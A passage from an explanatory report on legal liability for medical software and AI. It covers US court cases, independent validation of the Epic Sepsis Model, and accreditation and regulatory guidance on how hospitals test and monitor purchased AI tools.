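Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had to warn Harrison, but dissented because she thought only Harrison could sue if it didn't. The Taylors had already settled their claim about the hospital's credentialing, and in her view they were now trying to recover for it again from Intuitive. Her approach would leave hospitals to enforce the duty to warn, and they might not want to publicise how little they knew about their equipment.

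Miller (2017), an appellate lawyer, argues against the duty itself in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*. Miller points out that the surgeon uses the device and that the majority never explained how telling the hospital could have protected Taylor. Hospitals assess a doctor's training and experience but do not decide whether a particular patient should have a particular operation. Miller also expects the rule to discourage useful devices and to spread to other dangerous products.

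The objection about Taylor is a good one, because Bildsten already knew everything the hospital would have learned. But Miller overstates the difference between approving doctors and choosing patients. A hospital can grant privileges that exclude whole groups of patients, and a weight limit for a surgeon's first cases requires no judgement about individual patients. The Taylors would still have had to prove that Harrison would have adopted such a limit if Intuitive had warned it.

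Washington's hospital association also sided with Intuitive, arguing that hospitals are not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. Hospitals may also have had reason to resist warnings because, under the reasoning in *Johnson*, a hospital that has been warned can no longer say it did not know.

### The hospital's duty over its equipment

A hospital may also be liable in ordinary negligence for supplying defective equipment, a principle the Supreme Court of Georgia (1992) called well recognised in *Lamb v. Candler General Hospital*. The plaintiff alleged that staff had not replaced disposable parts in an instrument for eye surgery.

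In *Henley J. Ambrose v. Saint Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta, Inc* (2014), the Georgia Court of Appeals applied the same rule to a machine that depended on software. Henley Ambrose had back surgery in November 2010 under a microscope whose software controlled powerful lamps. The light burned his back, leaving a scar and lasting pain that kept him from working as a model. He sued only the hospital, alleging that it had supplied unsafe equipment and had not updated the software or warned the surgeon of the risk.

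The trial judge dismissed the case because Ambrose had not filed an expert's sworn statement, which Georgia requires in malpractice suits. The appeal judges reinstated the case. They explained that malpractice concerns professional judgement, whereas carrying out a decision already made is a matter of ordinary care. They did not decide whether the hospital had missed an update. On their reasoning, a patient could probably sue over neglected AI updates without an expert's statement, but a claim over the choice of a triage tool might count as malpractice because that choice involves more clinical judgement.

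### An order that started the next morning

In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeal court, considered a fault that arose from both the seller's design and the buyer's settings. Ruby Lowe's 25-year-old grandson had his gall bladder removed at Virginia Hospital Center in April 2016. He had sleep apnoea, so his surgeon wanted a monitor to measure his blood oxygen continuously and sound an alarm if it fell. The surgeon entered the order in Cerner's software at 4:34 p.m.

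She chose "daily" and "once" from the menus. The hospital had set orders marked "once" to start at 10 a.m., to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m. because Cerner had hard-coded that display and the hospital could not change it. The correct time appeared on a later list of 30 orders, but the surgeon had to scroll across several screens to see all the details, and the software let her sign everything without doing so. The patient was not continuously monitored overnight. She found him unresponsive at about 10:30 the next morning, and he was left with brain damage.

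The hospital and the surgeon's employer settled. Lowe sued Cerner for $50 million, alleging negligent design and failure to warn, and the trial judge ruled for the company without a trial. The Fourth Circuit voted two to one to send both claims back for trial, in an opinion that does not bind later courts.

Cerner's software had a government certificate for safety-enhanced design, but the majority held that Lowe could still rely on industry standards and on what users reasonably expect. Cerner also had notice of the danger, because in 2009 a doctor at another hospital had complained that the software delayed a patient's medicine until the next day. Cerner had responded by making the start time more visible on that hospital's screens. A buyer that asked Cerner about other customers' complaints and got an honest answer would have learned of the problem.

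Cerner blamed the hospital's settings, training and nurses, who had missed a check of the patient's vital signs. Under Virginia law an injury can have several legal causes, so Lowe did not have to rule out the others. To escape liability on this ground, Cerner would have to prove that its own negligence had not contributed to the injury "in the slightest degree". It could also argue at trial that the hospital was large and experienced enough to know the danger as well as Cerner did.

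Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, thought Lowe had sued Cerner because it could pay. Staff had used the software for six years without mishap, and nurses had also failed to act on the anaesthetist's separate order for continuous monitoring. Boranian (2022), on a drug and device law blog, also stresses that the system displayed the correct time when it asked for confirmation. These facts make the human errors look serious, but the first screen was still inaccurate. After choosing its 10 a.m. setting, the hospital could have found the discrepancy by entering a trial order and comparing the two screens.

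### A heart check built for older people

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic had a licence to use HeartWise, a programme of up to 31 tests. Clinic staff took the measurements and sent them to the company in Texas, where software labelled each result normal or abnormal. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner at the clinic told him he was healthy. He died of an inherited heart condition less than three weeks later. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images of his heart before he died.

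In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim that Sampson's widow brought against HeartWise. The licence left final decisions about patients to the clinic, so its doctors were responsible for interpreting scans and referring patients to a specialist. She had not alleged that the company entered Sampson's results wrongly, used inaccurate criteria or designed the programme badly. Her fraud claim over the company's website survived because a jury could find that statements on the site had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic.

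Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic, testifying that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. Like Bildsten, the clinic had used a product on a patient it did not suit. A buyer can guard against this by asking which patients the seller developed and tested the product for, and then barring staff from using it on anyone else.

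The clinic and its doctors still face the negligence claim, but only because they never asked the trial judge to dismiss it. That is the only reason the Alabama judges gave, although the Stanford HAI brief by Guha and Mello attributes the claim's survival to the allegation that the doctors should have questioned the software's result.

### The pattern in the case law

Guha and Mello drew their 51 decisions on software injuries from a review of 803 court cases, inside and outside medicine. They sort the medical cases into three groups: software that manages care or resources, as in *Lowe* and *Ambrose*; software that clinicians consult, as in *Sampson*; and software inside devices such as infusion pumps. Patients tend to lose if they can show that the software made an error but can't identify the design fault that caused it. Lowe's experts could point to two screens, but few patients could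 find an equivalent fault in a neural network. Patients would also struggle to prove that a doctor should have distrusted a particular result, because accuracy varies between groups of patients.

Published decisions are an incomplete record, since most settlements leave no ruling on who was at fault. The hospitals in *Taylor* and *Lowe* both settled, *Ambrose* was about paperwork, and the claim against the clinic in *Sampson* went back to the trial court. None of the four decisions resolves whether the buyer chose the product carefully.

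Courts have since become somewhat more willing to treat software as a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes a federal ruling in Florida that treated the chatbot app Character.AI this way. Cases about AI in operating theatres are at an early stage. Bishop's *AI Litigation Update* describes a Texas patient who asked in 2023 for evidence before suing over an allegedly defective AI component in a system for sinus surgery. Futurism reports that two patients who had strokes after sinus operations have since sued the same manufacturer, Acclarent. One suit alleges that the product was safer before the company added AI. If that is true, a hospital that had checked only the older version would have missed the danger.

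In July 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi dismissed part of a patient's case against the manufacturer of a robotic guidance system but let him amend his complaint (Mealey's, *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment*, 2026). None of these rulings decides what the seller of an AI tool must tell a hospital.

### How the two duties depend on each other

Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*, report that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws that would make AI companies disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The association also wants hospitals and other organisations that require the use of a particular AI product to be held responsible for the harmful errors that result. It represents physicians, who would bear less liability under this plan. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI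 argues in Tanner (2026), *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that for now the health system is responsible when something goes wrong.

A hospital's duty to check can achieve little without disclosure from the seller. Under *Johnson*, the duty covers only what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed, which may be almost nothing if the seller can stay silent. Disclosure is also of little use unless the hospital acts on it, and a seller that is sued will point to any warning the hospital ignored.

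A hospital's questions and fault reports can also limit what the seller can later deny. In Virginia a company must warn of dangers it knows or has reason to know about, so a hospital's written report of a fault can help prove that the company knew. If a hospital asks which patients a tool suits and gets a false answer, it may have a claim for misrepresentation, even if the licence leaves every clinical decision to its doctors. The hospital should ask before it buys, because it would have to show that it relied on the answer.

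## The Epic Sepsis Model: testing a purchased tool on local patients

A seller can answer a hospital's questions honestly and still quote figures that do not hold for that hospital's patients. This happened with a warning system for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often miss the first symptoms because they are vague.

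Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model combines items from a patient's record into a score between 0 and 100, which it recalculates every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic built the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations, and hundreds of hospitals later used it.

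### The test at Michigan Medicine

In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 admissions between December 2018 and October 2019 and checked whether the patients with high scores were the ones who developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of all the admissions.

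Epic reported in its documents that the model's area under the curve, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, was between 0.76 and 0.83. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63 and found that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare, the public insurer for older people, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that Epic had trained the model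 to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised, but did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions, 70 of them with sepsis, and the tool performs as it did in Michigan.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who get an alert, here 23 of 70, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who get no alert, here 772 of 930, or 83%. The positive predictive value is the share of patients with an alert who have sepsis, here 23 of 181, or just under 13%. The study reported 12%, calculated from unrounded figures. Staff would have to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

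The positive predictive value falls when the disease is rarer, even if the tool works equally well. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the tool would catch about 7 and wrongly flag about 167, so only 4% of alerts would be right. Accuracy, the share of all patients the tool classifies correctly, is even less helpful. It is about 80% in the table, but a tool that never raised an alert would score 93% on the same patients.

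All these figures except the area under the curve (AUC) depend on where the hospital sets the alert threshold. The AUC is the chance that, in a randomly chosen pair of one patient with sepsis and one without, the patient with sepsis has the higher score. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool would give 1. The patients in the table form 65,100 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.63 means the patient with sepsis has the higher score in about 41,000 of them.

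People easily misread the AUC as the share of cases caught. Tech Brew (2021), for example, reported that Epic's algorithm could accurately flag sepsis 76% of the time. A buyer who believed that would expect the tool to catch 53 of the 70 patients instead of 23.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. A higher threshold would spare ward doctors and nurses many false alarms. Epic added that hospitals need to tune the model before using it.

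The researchers used a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. The threshold has no effect on the AUC, so it cannot explain the 0.63 the researchers measured. As Epic said, hospitals need to adjust the tool locally, which is a reason for buyers to test it themselves before relying on Epic's figures.

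Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers seem to have reported this as a weakness, because those patients were about 7% of the patients with sepsis. The tool would have raised an alert in about 6,900 admissions, or 38 for each of the 183 patients. Some hospitals might accept that workload if earlier treatment saved enough lives, but the study did not measure whether it would.

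### Records made after treatment began

A test can make a model look better than it is by giving it credit for what doctors already know, a problem called label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so the patient's score rises at 12:20. At one o'clock the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before one o'clock will record a successful warning, although the doctor had started treatment before the score rose.

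In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how late scores affected the Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They calculated the accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the late scores. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to judge how ill a patient with an infection is, as signs that staff suspected sepsis.

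| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model ranked patients no better than chance when it used only data from before doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the definition, so the usual cut-off, the time the definition was met, let in many scores calculated after staff had acted. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) that the data may unintentionally encode clinicians' suspicions. This leakage may not explain the whole drop in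 performance, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model less information about each patient.

A hospital that sees only a vendor's summary cannot tell which of these calculations produced the figure. It should ask what the vendor counted as the start of sepsis, and whether the figure includes scores calculated after treatment began.

### Results at other hospitals

The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that the AUC ranged from 0.54 at one hospital to 0.72 at two others. Combining the nine-hospital study with the two from Michigan gave an average AUC of 0.65.

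In one more favourable before-and-after study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider this weak evidence because the study identified patients from billing codes. Staff who are watching for sepsis may also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment does not improve.

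Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, made of many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic also switched its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, a standard that requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

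In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, and version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Leakage was also much less of a problem, since the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

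False alarms remained common. When the alert was set to catch 60% of patients with sepsis, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had it. The threshold that caught 60% was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the tool catches 60% of the other cases and none of these, it catches about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

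In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show that the model's measured accuracy depends heavily on how its scores are evaluated. They tested version 2, without retraining, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.86 by the usual method, which uses only the highest score from each stay. But nurses see alerts as they come, without knowing which score will be the patient's highest. When the scores were judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

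### How many patients a test needs

A hospital that wants to know the tool's sensitivity learns it only from patients who have sepsis. The number it needs is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For a sensitivity near 33% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 0.01, or about 85 patients with sepsis. If 7% of admissions involve sepsis, the hospital needs about 1,200 admissions. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many.

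To estimate the sensitivity as precisely for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, the hospital needs 85 patients with sepsis from that group. That takes about 12,000 admissions across all patients, assuming sepsis is as common in the group as in the rest.

A large hospital can find these numbers in its records, but a small one may not be able to. The hospital group Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, a US category for small rural hospitals. Dutta and colleagues counted 102 sepsis cases among the 11,215 encounters there, including emergency visits, in five and a half months, an average of about nine cases a month at each hospital. At that rate, one hospital would need about nine months to collect 85 cases, and more than seven years if it drew them from only a tenth of its patients.

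After five and a half months, that hospital would have about 51 cases of sepsis. If the tool caught 17 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 46%. A test this small cannot measure the tool's performance precisely, but it can reveal a large exaggeration. If the vendor had promised 60%, for example, the hospital would already have good reason to doubt it.

Retraining version 2 is harder still for a small hospital. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters, which would take one of these hospitals almost three years to accumulate. The hospital could use older records, though these may reflect outdated practice. It could also pool its data with similar hospitals, but sites differed widely in the nine-hospital study, and an average would hide such differences. If a small hospital missed a weakness for this reason, a patient's lawyer might argue that it should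 have asked larger hospitals for their results.

### Testing before buying

The hospital should first write down which patients the tool will cover, who will receive the alerts, what they will do in response and how much warning they need. It must also define sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of the model at Mass General Brigham under three common definitions, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

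The choice of patients matters just as much. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 for all encounters but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, most of whom are fairly easy to rank below someone with sepsis. A hospital that wants alerts for its wards should therefore test the tool on patients like those on its wards.

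The hospital next tests the tool on records of past admissions. It uses the exact version on sale and ignores every score generated after staff first suspected sepsis. This test is quick and puts no patient at risk, and a tool that fails it needs no further testing. If the vendor retrains the model on the hospital's records, the test must use records left out of the retraining, because a model can do well on the cases it was trained on. Mass General Brigham trained version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on encounters from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024.

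Doctors should also review a random sample of patient notes. Sepsis-3, as researchers usually compute it, includes only patients for whom staff ordered both cultures and antibiotics. It leaves out anyone whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, the patients who most need a warning tool. The review could find some of them.

If the tool passes, the hospital can run a silent trial on current patients, with the scores hidden from staff. Old records are tidier than live ones, where a laboratory result may arrive late or a nurse may enter a blood pressure hours after taking it. A silent trial shows whether the tool still works with the data available at the time. It should last until the hospital has seen enough patients with the illness.

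The best time for a silent trial is before staff start using the tool. Once alerts are live, a false one may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the patient may then count as a sepsis case that the tool predicted correctly. Wong and colleagues recognised this risk in their study and would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to alerts, or what would happen if a system acted on its own outputs, so the hospital still needs to introduce the tool on a limited scale and monitor it closely.

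The hospital then compares the tool with what its staff already do. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied version 1 in 145,885 emergency encounters in Houston. The model caught 14.7% of the sepsis cases that its alerts were meant to predict within six hours. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. For a useful comparison, the hospital counts the patients the tool would have flagged before staff acted, measures how much earlier it would have flagged them, and weighs both against the extra assessments staff would have to make.

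At Mass General Brigham, version 2 did about as well when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores recorded after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, so they concluded that its performance did not drop significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. But under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores recorded after the first lactate test. A hospital whose doctors order that test early might therefore get less benefit from the tool than it would expect from an AUC of 0.89.

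The next step is to check how the tool performs in subgroups, though these often have too few patients for firm conclusions. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the tool caught 35% of patients with sepsis in the youngest age group and 67% of those over 69. Only 54 of the young patients had sepsis, so the true figure for them could be from 22% to 48%, but even the top of that range is well below the result for older patients. The tool also wrongly flagged about a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. It caught about 60% of Black patients with sepsis, close to the figure for white patients, but with only 77 cases the true figure could be as low as 49%.

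Finally, the hospital compares the results with the limits for refusing the tool, which it set before seeing any results. People who have spent months on a purchase can find reasons to accept almost any result. A hospital might decide, for example, to refuse a sepsis tool unless it catches at least 40% of cases before staff suspect them and requires no more than ten assessments for each case found. Version 1 would have failed both tests at Michigan, with a sensitivity of 20% and about 20 assessments per case. The hospital should also decide in advance what to do if the margin of error includes a limit. Extending the silent trial would usually be safer than buying the tool.

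The limit will differ between hospitals. A hospital with a dedicated sepsis team could cope with many more false alarms than one where a single nurse covers the ward at night. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a sensible balance might require 60% of alerts to be right, but version 2 never reached 50% at Mass General Brigham at any threshold.

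## The Joint Commission guidance: what US hospitals are asked to do and what they do

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance on choosing and monitoring AI tools. The Joint Commission's views matter to hospitals because they need accreditation to bill public and private insurers. CHAI is a non-profit whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. *AI Governance in Health Care*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Donelson, calls the guidance the first formal framework on AI from a US health care accreditor.

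Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* covers administrative software, such as billing and scheduling tools, as well as clinical tools. It has seven elements:

1. Policies and governance: people with suitable expertise oversee AI, and the hospital's board receives regular reports.
2. Privacy and transparency: the hospital protects patients' data and, "when appropriate", tells patients that AI directly affects their care.
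3. Data security: the hospital encrypts patient data and limits what vendors may do with it.
4. Quality monitoring: the hospital asks for evidence before buying a tool and keeps checking the tool afterwards.
5. Reporting of safety events: the hospital shares AI errors confidentially with an independent organisation.
6. Risk and bias assessment: the hospital looks for groups of patients whom the tool serves badly.
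7. Education and training: staff learn how to use each tool and what its limits are.

### What to ask the vendor

Before buying, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested the tool for its intended use, and whether the vendor will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. It should also ask about known risks and limitations, and how the vendor looked for bias and in which populations. The guidance suggests collecting the answers on a model card, a standard summary of what a tool is for and how it performs. Before signing the contract, the hospital and vendor should discuss who will monitor the tool.

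One passage of the Joint Commission guidance tells hospitals to request information from vendors. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, overstates this as a requirement that vendors supply their validation and bias-testing data. A hospital that asks and gets no answer has done what the passage requires, although another passage tells it to make sure that someone has tuned or tested the tool on local data.

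The audit rights are narrow too. The guidance advises hospitals to reserve a right to audit vendors for compliance with the data use agreement. That would let a hospital check whether a vendor resells patient records, but not investigate why the vendor's triage software underrates heart attacks. The guidance also doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a number of patients for a local test. It describes itself as an initial, high-level document.

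### What followed in 2026

More detailed advice came in May 2026, when CHAI (2026) released playbooks on eight areas, including vendor management, developed with help from more than 100 health care organisations. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for clinics in New York, lists the main steps for managing vendors: keeping an inventory of them, adding AI terms to their contracts, requiring openness about training data and reviewing each vendor every year. It also lists exit clauses, which let a buyer leave the contract, and a right to audit. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) supplies sample contract language and questions for vendors.

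The Joint Commission began offering a certificate in June. The scheme is voluntary, assesses the organisation and does not certify any product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. In August the patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*), which gives hospitals somewhere to send the reports the guidance asks for. The American College of Radiology will start a scheme with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

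None of this amounts to a general duty. Palmieri and colleagues noted in December 2025 that the Joint Commission had not made the guidance a condition of accreditation, and the certificate it has since introduced is optional.

### How voluntary guidance reaches a jury

A patient cannot sue a hospital simply for ignoring voluntary guidance, but can use the guidance to show what a reasonable hospital would have done. In *Darling*, the Illinois court let the jury consider accreditation standards as evidence of this kind. An expert witness would probably testify that the guidance reflects sound management, and the patient's lawyer would then show that the hospital never tested the tool on its own patients.

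A hospital sued by a patient for skipping a check could argue that the check was not possible or not appropriate, because much of the guidance applies only "when possible" or "as appropriate". It could also cite a small budget, which Palmieri and colleagues think courts may take into account. The patient must still prove that the missing check would have prevented the injury. The guidance may be more useful to doctors than to hospitals, because a doctor who is sued can cite it to argue that checking the software was the hospital's job.

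Baker Donelson's commentary suggests that a certificate could be evidence of responsible practice, and that organisations without a comparable framework may face closer scrutiny. But a certificate shows only that a hospital has a process, and a patient will want to know whether the hospital followed it for the tool that caused the harm. If a hospital promises quarterly checks in its policy and then skips them, the patient can use the policy as evidence against it, since *Darling* also let the jury consider the hospital's own bylaws.

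### The federal rule on discrimination

One duty is binding on nearly all hospitals because they receive federal money. Section 92.210 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids federally funded health programmes to discriminate through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.

The rule also requires hospitals to make ongoing "reasonable efforts to identify" tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and then to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The emergency triage software that Levin and colleagues studied uses age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it and consider whether those inputs lead to worse care for some patients. Software that never receives a patient's race could still perform badly for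 Black patients. That poor performance would not bring it under the duty to identify tools, although it might fall under the general prohibition.

Section 92.210 was still in force in June 2026. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the parts of the wider rule that a federal court had struck down to the extent that they covered gender identity. Section 92.210 is not on the list, and the notice confirms that the other provisions stand.

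A later change makes the general prohibition harder to interpret. In July the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means a discriminatory effect without a discriminatory purpose. The change took effect at once and without public consultation, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The harm from biased software is usually unintentional, so the department may now be less able or less willing to act when a tool works worse for one racial group. How far the change affects section 92.210 is unsettled. But Title VI does not cover sex, age or disability, and the duty to look for sensitive inputs does not depend on proof of a harmful effect.

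### How many hospitals check

Palmieri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nong, Adler-Milstein and others, which found that 61% of hospitals using AI had tested it for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested it for bias. The figures come from a 2023 supplement to the American Hospital Association's annual survey, in which hospitals report on their own technology. Respondents may have counted anything from a full silent trial to a quick look at a vendor's dashboard as testing, so the share that tested thoroughly is probably lower.

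These figures could matter in court. A hospital that skipped the accuracy test did less than most of its peers. Most hospitals skipped the bias test, and under *Darling* that would help a hospital that did the same, but it would not settle the case.

More recent figures are less well supported. According to CHAI's slides, 72% of health systems are using or piloting AI and under 30% have a formal governance framework, but the slides give no source for either figure. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* reports that relatively few organisations have well-developed policies on vetting vendors.

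Money and size explain part of the gap. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test locally. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues expect small hospitals to buy standard products and trust the vendor's assurances. Community health centres, according to CHAI, have stretched compliance teams, high staff turnover and little power to negotiate with vendors. A large hospital can refuse to sign a contract without audit rights, but a rural clinic has little leverage because vendors can easily do without its business.

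The Joint Commission's leaders say they designed the certificate for small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). Free templates will help a clinic that has nobody to write a policy, but they won't help it find enough patients for a test or reduce the reading. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide alone runs to more than 100 pages.

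### Watching a tool after purchase

The guidance recommends that hospitals monitor for drift, including in tools that keep learning after purchase. It recommends checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork, and running an extra check when an update might affect performance. It lets each hospital decide how often to run routine checks.

CHAI's risk tool helps a hospital decide how closely to monitor an AI system. It rates the system as low, medium or high risk on questions such as how close it is to patient care, whether an expert reviews its output and how much the buyer can see of its training data. Triage software would rate as high risk for closeness to the patient. It would rate as low risk for human review if a nurse always considers its recommendation before anyone acts on it, though that assumes the nurse has time to disagree. If the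 vendor reveals nothing about the training data, the software rates as high risk for transparency, which gives the hospital a reason to monitor it more closely.

Hospitals publish little about how they follow the guidance. In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced that it was the first health system to earn the Joint Commission's certificate. The assessors looked at its governance, privacy safeguards, training, and processes for reducing bias and monitoring performance. The announcement describes rigorous evaluation and ongoing monitoring under a formal governance structure. Another hospital could not copy the process from that description, because it gives no intervals or thresholds and does not identify who can switch a tool off.

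A usable plan has to be more specific. For a sepsis tool at a hospital with 1,000 admissions a month, 70 of them with sepsis, and alerts for 18% of patients, it might look like this:

| What to measure | How often | Who receives the result | What should prompt action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data and the software version | Daily, automatically | IT staff and the doctor responsible for the tool | Laboratory results stop arriving, or the version changes without notice |
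| Share of patients with an alert | Monthly | The doctor responsible for the tool | Below 14% or above 22% |
| How often and how quickly staff respond | Monthly | Ward managers | Staff start to ignore alerts |
| Sensitivity and positive predictive value | Every three months | The AI committee | Results below the limits set before purchase |
| Results by age, sex and race | Yearly | The AI committee and the board | One group does clearly worse than the rest |

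The limits for the alert rate come from a standard calculation. If the true rate is p and the hospital has n admissions, chance alone makes the monthly figure vary with a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

which here is √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 1,000), or 1.2 percentage points. A result more than three standard errors from 18% is very unlikely to be chance. At a hospital with 100 admissions a month, the standard error is 3.8 points, so the alert rate could climb to 29% without crossing the same kind of limit. Small hospitals therefore notice drift later as well as testing less.

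Accuracy needs to be measured over a longer interval because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of sepsis cases. With 70 cases, a measured sensitivity of 33% has a margin of error of 11 points. Three months of cases reduce the margin to about 6 points.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Once staff act on a tool's alerts, its measured accuracy is no longer a simple guide to its quality. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate. The tool identifies these patients as well after launch as it did in a silent trial, when staff didn't see its alerts. But prompt treatment now prevents deterioration in half of the flagged patients who would otherwise have deteriorated. If those patients are counted as false alarms, the tool's measured accuracy falls even though its predictions are just as good.

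| | Silent trial | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 200 | 200 |
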